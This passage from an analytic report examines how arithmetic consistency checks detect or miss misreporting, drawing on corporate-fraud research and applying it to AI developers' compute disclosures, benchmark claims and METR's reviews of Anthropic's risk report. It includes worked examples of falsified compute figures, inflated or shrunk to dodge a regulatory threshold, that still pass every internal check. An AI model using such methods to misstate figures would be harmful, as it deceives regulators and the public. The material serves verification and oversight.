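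Known fraud is much rarer. In a letter to the SEC, Fang (2021) summarised a study of US companies from 1996 to 2005. Of the companies' quarterly accounts, 1.21% contained a deliberate misstatement and 2.75% an unintentional one, so about 70% of the known misstatements were honest mistakes. The study classed a misstatement as deliberate if there were signs such as a fraud investigation or regulatory action.

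Studies like this can count only the fraud that someone discovered. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* examines whether that is all the fraud there is or only a small part of it. If careful fraudsters make their figures add up and also escape detection, researchers will count them as honest and overestimate how often dishonest companies make arithmetic mistakes.

### Whether small mistakes predict larger ones

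Preeti Choudhary, Kenneth Merkley and Katherine Schipper studied accounting errors that companies had corrected but considered immaterial, meaning too small to affect investors' decisions. According to the University of Arizona (2021), where Choudhary teaches, these errors predicted further errors, both large and small, and serious weaknesses in the companies' internal controls. Choudhary said they were at least as good a warning sign as the larger errors that force a company to restate its accounts.

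The evidence is weaker for more serious problems. Beyer, Draeger and Rapley (2020), in *Audit Engagement Review*, looked for wrong dates, misspellings and missing wording in the auditors' reports attached to 1,875 annual reports from 1,148 companies. These slips were linked to small later corrections to the same accounts, but not to the more serious corrections known as revisions and restatements. Slips were also more common when auditors finished close to the filing deadline, so many of them probably came from haste.

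Gillette, Jayaraman and Zimmerman (2017), in *Accounting Restatements*, tried to separate sloppiness from dishonesty. They used the spelling errors in each company's annual report, and how long before the deadline it filed, to estimate how much the company invested in accounting. The chance of a restatement the following year was 7.3% for the tenth of companies with the fewest accounting resources and 5.7% for the tenth with the most.

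They then split the restatements into errors and irregularities, which include fraud. Poor accounting resources strongly predicted errors. They had no effect of their own on irregularities once the model included managers' incentives to misreport, but those incentives also stopped being a statistically significant predictor. Companies in financial trouble often have both a small accounting staff and a reason to cheat, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

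These studies suggest that a failed sum is a good reason to check a developer's other figures for mistakes and a much weaker reason to suspect fraud, although spelling mistakes and wrong dates are only an analogy for failed sums.

### Looking for false figures in their digits

Some researchers have looked for dishonesty in the digits themselves. In many collections of numbers that span several orders of magnitude, the first digits follow a pattern called Benford's law. The share of numbers whose first digit is *d* is:

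share = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

About 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. People who make up numbers often fail to reproduce this pattern.

*A New Tool to Detect Financial Reporting Irregularities* (Amiram, Rouen and Bozanic, 2014) scores US companies' annual accounts by how far their first digits depart from Benford's law. Of the accounts from 2001 to 2011, 84% followed Benford's law. When a company had restated its accounts, the corrected figures followed it more closely than the originals. The comparison is useful because both versions describe the same company in the same year. Companies that faced SEC enforcement also had higher scores than others in the two years before it.

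The published version, *Financial statement errors* (Amiram, Bozanic and Rouen, 2015), presents the score mainly as a measure of error. That is the safer description, because no one can tell from a digit whether someone mistyped a number or invented it. But the paper also states that the score predicts the misstatements the SEC pursues.

Walker (2021) later challenged that claim in *Machine Learning and Corporate Fraud Detection*, using the paper's own regression to estimate the size of the effect. Moving a company from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the score lowered its probability of an SEC case by only 0.08 percentage points, from about 0.21% to 0.13%. The effect was also in the wrong direction, since companies that departed further from Benford's law were less likely to face a case. Amiram and colleagues explained this by saying that these companies had run out of room to manipulate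 their figures.

*Compared to What?* found that the score predicted SEC cases less well than the F-Score, an established model that combines seven measures from a company's accounts. The score also did worse than picking out companies by sales growth alone.

*Divergence from Benford's law fails to measure financial statement accuracy* (Cano-Rodríguez, Núñez-Nickel and Licerán-Gutiérrez, 2025) identifies a more basic problem, which is that an error of any size can raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged. For example, raising revenue from $1.9 billion to $2.0 billion changes the first digit, but raising it from $2.0 billion to $2.9 billion does not.

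Other researchers still see promise in digit tests. In *Catch me if you can*, Chakrabarty, Moulton and colleagues (2025) reported their highest accuracy when they combined a new Benford-based score with the F-Score. *Detecting Fraud in Development Aid* examined expense reports from a World Bank project in Kenya using tests designed to distinguish fraud from error, and a forensic audit supported the results.

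Tests based on Benford's law would be little use on AI disclosures, which contain too few numbers. *Corporate Financial Misconduct and Accounting Reporting Complexity* (Liu, Haislip and colleagues, 2025) excluded any company accounts with fewer than 100 line items, and many model cards would have fewer than that. Benchmark scores also can't exceed 100%, and those of good models often cluster near the top, so there is no reason to expect honest scores to follow Benford's law.

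### How much a failure should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows what a failure is worth as evidence:

odds of dishonesty after a failure = odds before × (failure rate of dishonest reporters / failure rate of honest reporters)

Suppose 1.2% of reporters are dishonest, close to Fang's rate for deliberate misstatements, and 25% of honest reporters fail the test, as in the first XBRL filings. The table shows the probability that a reporter who fails is dishonest. The last column repeats the calculation for a reader who assumes a higher rate of dishonesty.

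| Failure rate of dishonest reporters | Probability after a failure, starting from 1.2% | Probability after a failure, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0.6% | 5.3% |
| 25% | 1.2% | 10% |
| 50% | 2.4% | 18% |
| 100% | 4.6% | 31% |

Nobody knows which row of the table describes AI developers. If honest and dishonest reporters fail equally often, a failure doesn't change the probability of dishonesty. Even if every dishonest reporter failed, the probability would rise from 1.2% to only 4.6%, because about 20 honest reporters would fail for each dishonest one. In the first row, dishonest reporters fail less often than honest ones, so a failure is mild evidence of honesty. This could happen if people with something to hide check their sums more carefully.

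A failure would be much more informative if honest reporters rarely failed. If 1% of honest reporters and 25% of dishonest ones failed, a failure would raise the probability that a reporter is dishonest from 1.2% to 23%.

Rare events are hard to detect even with a good test. Walker considers a hypothetical fraud test that catches 95% of frauds and wrongly flags 5% of honest companies. If 0.5% of companies commit fraud, only 8.7% of the companies it flags will be guilty. Existing fraud models are much less accurate than this hypothetical test.

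Several failures in one report add less evidence of dishonesty than they seem to, because a careless developer is likely to make many mistakes. Failures also clustered in emissions reporting, where Shell and a few other companies accounted for a large share of the failed breakdowns.

The direction of a gap is some evidence of whether the reporter was honest, which is the idea behind the good-faith test in the emissions study. If honest mistakes favour the reporter half the time and dishonest ones always do, a favourable gap doubles the odds of dishonesty compared with a gap whose direction is unknown. Most of the probabilities in the table would still be low.

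How readers should respond to a failure also depends on how much harm a mistaken response would do. *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors* found that several fraud models were worth using for regulators, who can open only a limited number of investigations, but that few were worth using for investors. Asking an AI developer to explain a gap does very little harm, so a failure is reason enough to ask. A public accusation of dishonesty could do serious harm if it were wrong, so it needs far better evidence.

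### How honest mistakes help dishonest reporters

Honest mistakes can also make cheating easier. Fang and two colleagues, Allen Huang and Wenyu Wang, modelled a manager's report as the sum of three parts:

reported earnings = true earnings + honest error + deliberate bias

Investors see only the total, so when honest errors are common, deliberate bias is harder to detect and cheating is less risky. But investors then also pay less attention to reported earnings, so the manager gains less from inflating them.

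The researchers compared companies' deliberate misstatements with the share of other companies in the same industry that made honest ones in the same quarter. As honest mistakes became more common, deliberate misstatement first rose and then fell. The turning point was well above the average error rate, so for most companies, more honest mistakes in the industry meant more manipulation. The researchers also found that manipulation was harder to detect in industries with more errors.

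If a quarter of honest AI developers publish tables that don't add up, a dishonest developer could plausibly blame a failed sum on a typing error. That excuse would be less believable if honest developers checked their tables before publishing. This is a reason to correct small arithmetic errors even when nobody suspects fraud.

### Why a false report can always add up

The summation test requires only that the parts of a report add up to its total, so a developer can pass it by choosing all but one of the numbers freely and calculating the last. For example, a developer that wants to report 8 million GPU-hours over three stages can write 6 million for the first and 1.5 million for the second, then enter the remaining 0.5 million for the third, whatever the stages actually used.

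Each further independent identity, such as a product check, removes one choice:

free choices = reported numbers − independent identities

A reporter with at least one free choice left can usually find false figures that pass every check. The main limit is plausibility, because a calculated figure might be negative or absurdly large.

An identity removes one of a developer's free choices only if readers know every other number in it. The hardware formula for compute includes utilisation, so if the developer doesn't publish utilisation, the formula only limits the possible values of compute. Publishing more figures doesn't necessarily help. If a developer adds an emissions figure equal to its GPU-hours multiplied by a published rate, the report gains one number and one identity, so the developer has as many free choices as before.

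### A report inflated by 20%

The hypothetical developer below trained a dense model with 50 billion parameters on H100 chips. It has inflated its reported token counts, GPU-hours, compute and energy by 20%.

| Figure | True value | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 50 billion | 50 billion |
| Tokens from web pages | 7.0 trillion | 8.4 trillion |
| Tokens from code | 2.0 trillion | 2.4 trillion |
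| Tokens from books and papers | 1.0 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
| Total tokens | 10.0 trillion | 12.0 trillion |
| GPU-hours, first stage | 1.50 million | 1.80 million |
| GPU-hours, second stage | 0.40 million | 0.48 million |
| GPU-hours, third stage | 0.10 million | 0.12 million |
| Total GPU-hours | 2.00 million | 2.40 million |
| Training compute | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Utilisation | 42% | 42% |
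| Energy used by the chips | 1.40 gigawatt-hours | 1.68 gigawatt-hours |

The false report passes all five checks:

- The three token counts add up to 12.0 trillion.
- The three stages add up to 2.40 million GPU-hours.
- 6 × 50 billion × 12 trillion = 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- At 42% of the H100's peak speed, 2.40 million GPU-hours also give 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Dividing the energy by the GPU-hours gives 700 watts per chip, the same as in the true figures.

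The report contains twelve numbers and five identities, so the developer had seven free choices and needed only one to inflate the figures, the factor of 1.2. The sums still match, and so do the product checks, because each side of a product check contains exactly one inflated quantity. The developer did not inflate parameters or utilisation, and doing so would have made the product checks fail.

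A developer that wanted to avoid regulation would scale its figures down instead. If a model really took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, cutting the reported tokens, GPU-hours and compute by 20% would give 9.6 × 10²⁴, just below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The figures would still pass all the checks. The true figure would also be within the European Commission's 30% margin, although that margin doesn't permit a developer to report a figure it knows to be false.

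Fabricated test scores can pass too. If a developer invents a whole number of correct answers and divides it by the number of questions, the score will always pass GRIM.

### Misleading totals that are still correct sums

A developer can also balance a breakdown with a line called "other". If the developer calculates that line by subtracting the named parts from the total, the breakdown will always add up, even if some named parts are wrong. Honest developers do this too. Xu and colleagues, for example, described part of the GPU-hours for Apertus 1.5 as "the remainder". An "other" line worth 2% of the total leaves little room to overstate the named parts, but one worth 40% makes the breakdown almost useless as a check.

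A report can also pass the summation test if it leaves a category out of both the parts and the total. The developer in the opening example could drop its 0.8 million GPU-hours for synthetic data and report a total of 7.9 million, the sum of its other two stages. The new total might even match the product check more closely, because six operations per parameter per token covers training on the data but not generating it.

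Choosing a convenient boundary for what is counted can have the same effect without any false statement. DeepSeek disclosed that its cost figure for V3 excluded earlier research, so careful readers could allow for this. Casper and colleagues describe less obvious methods. If the rules exempt openly available resources, a developer could release a partly trained model publicly, continue training it, and omit the earlier training from its total. They suggest that regulators could still count a developer's own recent releases, such as those from the previous six months. They also warn that formally separate companies could split one project so that none of them reaches a threshold.

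WorldCom, an American telephone company, committed accounting fraud by moving costs from one category to another. It paid other companies to carry calls over their networks. These payments were running costs, which should have reduced its profit immediately, but executives recorded some of them as investments, whose cost a company spreads over many years. In June 2002, WorldCom disclosed that it had done this with $3.055 billion of costs in 2001 and $797 million in the first quarter of 2002, about $3.85 billion in total.

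The books still balanced, because every dollar moved out of costs was recorded as an asset and raised profit before tax by a dollar, which increased the owners' equity on the other side of the balance sheet. The cash figures also added up, because the payments moved from the operating section to the investment section without changing the total cash spent. WorldCom's internal auditors uncovered the fraud by looking for documents to support the entries, which the executives could not provide.

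### Withholding the breakdown

The easiest way to avoid failing a summation test is to publish only the total. Some evidence from company accounts suggests that dishonest reporters offer less detail. Hoberg and Lewis (2015), in *Do Fraudulent Firms Produce Abnormal Disclosure?*, analysed the section of annual reports in which managers discuss results, and found that managers of fraudulent companies played up good performance but gave fewer details about where it came from.

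Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in 7,687 sets of annual accounts from 2016 to 2021. Companies that seemed more likely to be misreporting attached fewer XBRL labels to their accounts, which gave readers fewer separate items to examine. This evidence is weaker because the researchers identified likely misreporting mainly with the Benford score that Cano-Rodríguez and colleagues dispute, although a second fraud measure gave similar results. A dishonest company might also overwhelm readers with detail instead.

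AI developers often have innocent reasons to withhold a breakdown. Many want to keep their methods from competitors, and most of the leading ones publish very little about compute. If nearly all developers withhold the figures, doing so barely changes the probability that any one of them is dishonest, but it leaves readers with nothing to test. A developer's decision to stop publishing a breakdown is more suspicious, especially if the total has moved in its favour.

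### Publishing only the best result

A developer can also mislead readers by choosing which real score to publish. When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it reported that an "experimental chat" version of Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena, the site that runs Chatbot Arena. This put it second on the leaderboard. Meta disclosed in the announcement that it had optimised this version for conversation, but it released a different version for download. When LMArena added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd.

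Meta's spokeswoman replied that the company experiments with all kinds of custom versions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied a separate accusation that Meta had trained the models on test questions. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model had been customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena also updated its policies and published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests so that people could judge the answers themselves.

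The score came from real votes, but it was for a different model from the one most readers had in mind. No arithmetic check would have caught this, because a single score has no parts to add up.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* came out later that month and reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site before the launch. LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors, and that a developer was not treated unfairly just because another chose to submit more versions. It also said that it published scores only for publicly released models, so developers could not simply report their highest score from private testing. That is a reasonable safeguard, but it had not worked for Llama 4, because Meta had not released the version in second place.

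Choosing the best of many versions raises a score partly through luck and partly because some versions really do appeal more to voters. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest would be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after the launch would gradually remove the advantage due to luck, but not the advantage due to real appeal. Luck is unlikely to explain a drop as large as the one from second place to 32nd, so the experimental version was probably much better at winning votes than the one Meta released.

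### How consistency makes lying harder

A false report can pass every check, but in the report inflated by 20%, the developer had to change ten of the twelve figures to make it pass. If it had inflated only the compute, both formulas for compute would have failed. If it had changed only total GPU-hours, the sum of the stages, the hardware formula and the energy check would all have failed.

In a large company, engineers may count the GPU-hours, a data team the tokens, and someone else the energy use for an environmental report. The numbers appear in a model card, a technical report and documents for regulators, often months apart. Anyone falsifying them has to persuade several people to cooperate, or change the figures without those people noticing. If ten figures were altered and each had an independent 5% chance of containing a slip, the chance of at least one slip would be about 40%.

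This protection is weakest when one person controls all the figures, because that person can multiply every figure by 1.2 and they will still add up. It is stronger when the figures have to agree with documents the company has already published. It can also last beyond a single model. If a developer understates the compute for one model and later trains another from the same weights, it has to repeat the false figure in the new cumulative total or explain why the two disclosures don't match.

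A coordinated lie is also harder to explain away once discovered. Intent is difficult to prove from one wrong number, which could be a typing error. That explanation is much less plausible when ten figures, in documents from different teams, are all 20% too high. An investigator would still have to rule out a shared source, because one honest mistake in an early log can carry through to every figure later calculated from it.

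## Comparing reports with records the developer does not control

A report with all its figures inflated by 20% can pass every internal check, but it will not match an accurate electricity meter or cloud bill. Researchers have checked companies' reported emissions against regulatory filings and satellite data. They have also compared what the same company told different audiences.

### Emissions figures against other records

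Many companies that answer CDP's questionnaire also publish their emissions in an annual or sustainability report. The company controls both figures, so comparing them is a weak external check, but they should still agree. Depoers, Jeanjean and Jerome (2016), in *Voluntary Disclosure of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, compared the two for listed French companies and found that the figures in the companies' own reports were significantly lower. Companies whose figures differed explained their methods more fully. The researchers see this as an attempt to appear credible, though a company with an honest reason for the difference would also want to explain it.

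Clarity AI's *1 in 5 companies have disparities between CDP GHG emissions reporting* (2023) covers 859 companies that reported to CDP in 2022. About a fifth gave CDP a different figure from the one in their own report. Roughly 10% of the differences were smaller than a tenth, and 20% were larger than half. Unlike the French study, this one found no tendency to report lower figures in either place. Clarity AI sells sustainability data to investors, so it benefits if they distrust the free figures, but it attributes about 80% of the differences to human error.

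US utilities allow a stricter comparison, because they must report emissions from their large facilities to the Environmental Protection Agency. A utility's CDP total should cover the whole company, so it should be at least as large as the total it reports to the agency. For 2013 and 2014, some of the largest emitters gave CDP a smaller number. Different boundaries could explain part of this, since a utility that owns half of a power plant might count half of the plant's emissions for CDP, while the agency's figure covers the whole plant.

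The most dramatic result comes from Lepere, Maso and colleagues (2025), in *Emissions dissonance*. They used estimates from Climate TRACE, a non-profit project that combines data from more than 300 satellites with readings from sensors on land, at sea and in the air. They added up each company's share of the emissions from its facilities in 2022 and compared the result with the Scope 1 figure it had reported. Only 279 companies had exactly matching names in both databases:

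| Reported emissions compared with observed emissions | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20% | 29 | 10% |
| At least 20% higher | 175 | 63% |
| At least 20% lower | 75 | 27% |

For the 75 companies in the last row, observed emissions were 3.4 times reported emissions, a difference of 0.33 billion tonnes. This ratio is a poor guide to a typical company, because the researchers calculated it only for companies whose observed emissions were far above their reported emissions. More than twice as many companies reported too much by the same measure.

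Lepere and colleagues have a good explanation for the 175 companies whose observed emissions were lower than their reported emissions. Climate TRACE does not cover all of a large company's operations, so its total will often be too low. Missing facilities can't explain the 75 companies whose observed emissions were higher. The researchers checked the reported figures for all 75 by hand and found only three small discrepancies, none of which changed the result.

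The observed figures remain uncertain because Climate TRACE relies partly on models of how oil fields and refineries work, and it doesn't publish numerical margins of error for them. Energy companies made up 63% of the under-reporters but only 28% of the sample. This could be because the industry misses many of its methane leaks or because the models overestimate emissions from oil and gas. Other measurements support the first explanation. Lepere and colleagues cite research that found emissions about three times the reported level across six US regions.

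A summation test on the CDP form would have missed most of these problems:

| Problem | Result of the summation test |
|---|---|
| The CDP form and the company's own report give different totals | Pass, if the CDP form adds up |
| The total and the breakdown both cover only the company's headquarters | Pass |
| The total is in tonnes per unit of revenue, but the breakdown is in tonnes | Fail |
| The company leaves a power station out of both the total and the breakdown | Pass |
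| Nobody at the company measured a methane leak | Pass |

The second and third problems are based on Clarity AI's examples of real companies. The company in the third example would also have passed the summation test if it had left the breakdown blank or used the wrong unit throughout.

### Whether assurance makes totals more reliable

Garcia-Vega and colleagues found almost no relationship between assurance and whether breakdowns added up. The evidence on totals is more favourable to verification. In Clarity AI's data, 15% of companies with third-party verification had mismatched figures, compared with 27% of those without. However, companies that pay for verification may be more careful anyway. Verification also does not guarantee a sensible boundary, as the company that told CDP only about its headquarters had verified data.

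Lepere and colleagues give a similar warning. Of the 75 apparent under-reporters, 35 (47%) said their sustainability reporting was audited. Audits were more common in the full sample, at 63%, but they no longer predicted under-reporting once the researchers accounted for industry, location and size.

An analysis for the European Commission compared assured and unassured emissions figures from European companies between 2017 and 2021. It adjusted for differences such as size, debt and whether a company was in a highly polluting industry. It estimated that average Scope 1 figures would be 4.5% to 8% higher if every company had assurance than if none did. This could mean that assurers find missing emissions, or that they prefer cautious estimates.

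The size of the effect is doubtful because the calculation appears to mix up its units. It used the logarithm of emissions, which averaged about 10, and expressed the effect as a percentage of that average. An effect of 4.5% to 8% is then a difference of 0.45 to 0.8 in the logarithm, which would make emissions roughly 60% to 120% higher. Assurance is unlikely to double a company's reported emissions, so much of the gap probably reflects other differences between the two groups. The analysis is some evidence that assured totals are higher, but poor evidence of how much assurance raises them.

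Assurance had little or no effect on Scope 2 figures, which cover purchased energy. A company can usually calculate these from its electricity bills and standard conversion factors, so there is less to get wrong. An AI developer that rents its chips has a similar record in its cloud bill. A developer that owns its data centres has no cloud bill, though it still buys electricity.

### Estimating developers' chips from power and spending

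Outsiders can't see AI developers' cloud bills, but they can estimate how many chips a developer uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) does this for the largest developers, counting different chips as equivalent numbers of Nvidia H100s according to their peak speed. The estimates for the end of 2025 are:

| Developer | H100 equivalents (millions) | 90% interval (millions) | Main evidence |
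|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's estimated chips, and DeepMind's estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Power capacity in a memo by OpenAI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's estimated chips, and the lab's estimated share |

To estimate how many chips OpenAI uses, Epoch AI starts with the company's disclosure that it used 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that each year's new capacity has the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling shortly before. For example, if OpenAI added 100 megawatts and H100s made up 60% of the power capacity Nvidia sold, 60 megawatts of the addition would be H100s. Each H100 needs about 1,500 watts with its supporting equipment, so that would be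 about 40,000 chips. Epoch AI also allows for rounding in OpenAI's figures, delays in installing chips, and a 10% chance that the disclosed power includes cooling and other overheads.

A second method divides OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, $16.3 billion in 2025, by the price of renting a chip. It gives 1.64 million H100 equivalents, very close to the first estimate. The estimates for the end of 2024 differ more, at 506,000 from the spending method and 384,000 from the power method. Their intervals overlap, so Epoch AI regards the two methods as reasonably consistent.

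This agreement is useful, but neither method is fully independent of OpenAI. OpenAI disclosed the power figure itself, and the spending figure may also have come from inside the company. The two figures could still agree if OpenAI had exaggerated both. Nvidia's annual report is more independent, but it mentions only that an unnamed AI company accounted for a "meaningful amount" of revenue through cloud providers.

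Anthropic's figures are harder to reconcile. OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. OpenAI has an interest in how large its rival looks, but both figures could be accurate. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and it uses many cheaper chips designed by Amazon and Google. Epoch AI estimates that two Amazon sites probably gave Anthropic the equivalent of 500,000 to 700,000 H100s, before counting its other chips, so a total above one million H100 equivalents is plausible.

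The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta depend heavily on how each parent company divides its chips. Epoch AI says its estimate of DeepMind's share involves "significant guesswork" and puts it between about a third and two-thirds of Google's working chips.

Anyone running a summation test on these estimates should expect small gaps. Google's 1.23 million H100 equivalents in Nvidia chips and 3.73 million in its own chips add up to 4.96 million, but the stated total is 4.98 million. Each estimate is the median, or middle value, of many simulated outcomes, and the medians don't have to add up even when the parts equal the total in every simulation.

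Even a perfect count of chips would be a poor check on the compute used for a single model. Running 1.74 million H100s for 90 days at 30% utilisation would perform about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is 0.25% of that. If OpenAI reported 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that took 2 × 10²⁵, the difference would be smaller than the uncertainty about its chips. The estimates could expose a developer that claimed more compute than it could have used, but they can't detect this kind of understatement.

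### What listing documents add

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI developers, disclosed how much they had spent on compute for research and development when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared this spending with the estimated cost of training the models each company released:

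| Company | Research and development compute | Final training runs, as share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The OpenAI row comes from an earlier estimate, not a listing document. For the other two companies, Denain and Wu matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later, since a company pays for training before it releases a model. They converted each model's estimated compute into dollars:

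cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

They assumed utilisation of 15% to 35% for most training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, then repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values. Together, those ranges allow the estimated cost of the same model to vary by a factor of almost five. For DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, the formula would give between $2.6 million and $12 million, using the 8-bit speed that Denain and Wu assume. DeepSeek's own figure of $5.3 million is well within this range, but the range is wide enough to include many incorrect figures too.

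MiniMax's share is particularly uncertain because it depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model that could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. Denain and Wu estimate that Hailuo 02 cost $18 million, which they say is about 40% of MiniMax's training total. But 22.6% of $141 million is $32 million, and $18 million is 56% of that. The percentages may again differ because these figures are medians, but the gap is large enough to be worth asking about.

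The article also gives two different utilisation ranges for reinforcement learning, 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. Lower utilisation means more GPU-hours for the same number of operations, so the appendix's range would roughly triple the typical estimate for that stage.

The shares also measure spending rather than operations, and chips tend to do less useful work per hour in experiments than in a final run. If final runs took 10% of the spending but used the chips twice as efficiently, they would account for about 18% of the operations. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers only services bought from other companies, not its own hardware, so the true share could be lower than 12.3%.

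Despite these problems, the conclusion that final runs account for less than half of spending is fairly secure. The final runs would have to cost more than twice as much as estimated to reach half of MiniMax's spending, and four times as much to reach half of Z.ai's. The Olmo 3 developers' own records support the same conclusion, since final runs took 18% of GPU-hours. A developer that reports compute only for its final run is therefore probably leaving out most of what it spent, even if the figure is accurate.

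### Running the evaluations again

An outsider who can use a model can test a published score by rerunning the benchmark, though the two scores will rarely match exactly. Suppose a developer reports 80% on 200 questions and an independent laboratory gets 75%. Chance alone could give each score a standard error of about 3 percentage points and the difference between them a standard error of about 4, so a five-point gap would not be unusual.

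A much larger and well-known mismatch involved OpenAI's o3 model. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. When Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the released model in April 2025, it scored about 10%. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, since OpenAI's test had 180 problems and Epoch AI's had 290. But the two tests used different sets of problems, OpenAI may have let the model work for longer, and the released model was a different version from the one announced. OpenAI's score could have been correct for the system it tested, but it was a poor guide to how well the model customers received would perform.

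Outside evaluators also run their own tests, which check a developer's general description of a model more than any particular score. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. These results were consistent with roughly steady progress and with the limited evidence Anthropic shared. But the tasks were not hard enough to show the limit of the model's abilities, so these results alone could not have ruled out a considerably stronger model.

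An outside evaluator's conclusion can also rest largely on the developer's figures. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. It ran a few tests itself during ten working days of access. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR disclosed all of this, so readers can see that only its own tests were independent evidence about the model's performance.

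### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, including the risk that AI would greatly accelerate AI research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version that METR was able to read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

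METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement, "not yet by a factor of 2", was consistent with that figure, so no arithmetic check could have found a mistake in it. But the statement could equally describe a speed-up of 1.2, and readers could not tell how close the estimate was to 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

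METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models was low as of 15 July. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR needed far more than the private report to make its own estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

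METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. On that index, progress was 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

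Anthropic described how much AI sped up its research in the summer, while METR estimated the overall pace of improvement in October, whatever its cause, so METR's estimate does not directly correct Anthropic's number. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the overall pace doubled, AI alone would account for a factor of about 1.7 or 1.8, which is still below two. METR's criticism is therefore strongest when applied to how Anthropic described its uncertainty.

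Readers still have to trust METR, because nobody outside METR and Anthropic can repeat the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and explain which important evidence was missing, which is much better than a silent redaction.

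The terms of access matter as much as the evaluator's skill. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers another section of the same risk report and is based only on Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication, but did neither. With the internal report, the reviewers could have noticed softened wording like the "factor of 2" statement, but could not have checked the data behind it.

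### What verifying declared compute would require

METR's review took eleven weeks of cooperation from one company. A regulator checking many developers, or governments checking one another, would need something more routine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into declared and undeclared uses of compute. For declared uses, an inspector must confirm that the developer produced its models as claimed and that the reported evaluation results are correct. The inspector must also account for the use of known data centres and look for undeclared ones.

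They describe six sources of evidence:

| Source | What it could provide | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Logs of what the chips did | Unsolved technical problems; some chips may need replacing |
| Devices that monitor data passing between chips | A comparison of that data with the declared work | Inspectors and developers must both trust the devices |
| Power meters and similar sensors | An independent estimate of total computing work | Methods for interpreting the readings need more research |
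| Whistleblower programmes | Reports of violations from staff | Depends on people coming forward |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts that inspectors can compare | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the developer's help | Other countries may be unable to check it |

The power-meter approach is a summation test whose total comes from meters the developer does not control, so the developer could not make the figures agree just by reducing its declared total. Inspectors would rerun parts of the declared work to check that the developer had described it correctly, then check whether all the declared work added up to the total implied by the meters. A data centre with 20,000 chips running for 30 days, for example, has 14.4 million GPU-hours. If the developer declares 9 million for training, 3 million for research and 1.5 million for idle time, 0.9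 million are unaccounted for. At 40% utilisation on H100s, that is enough for about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

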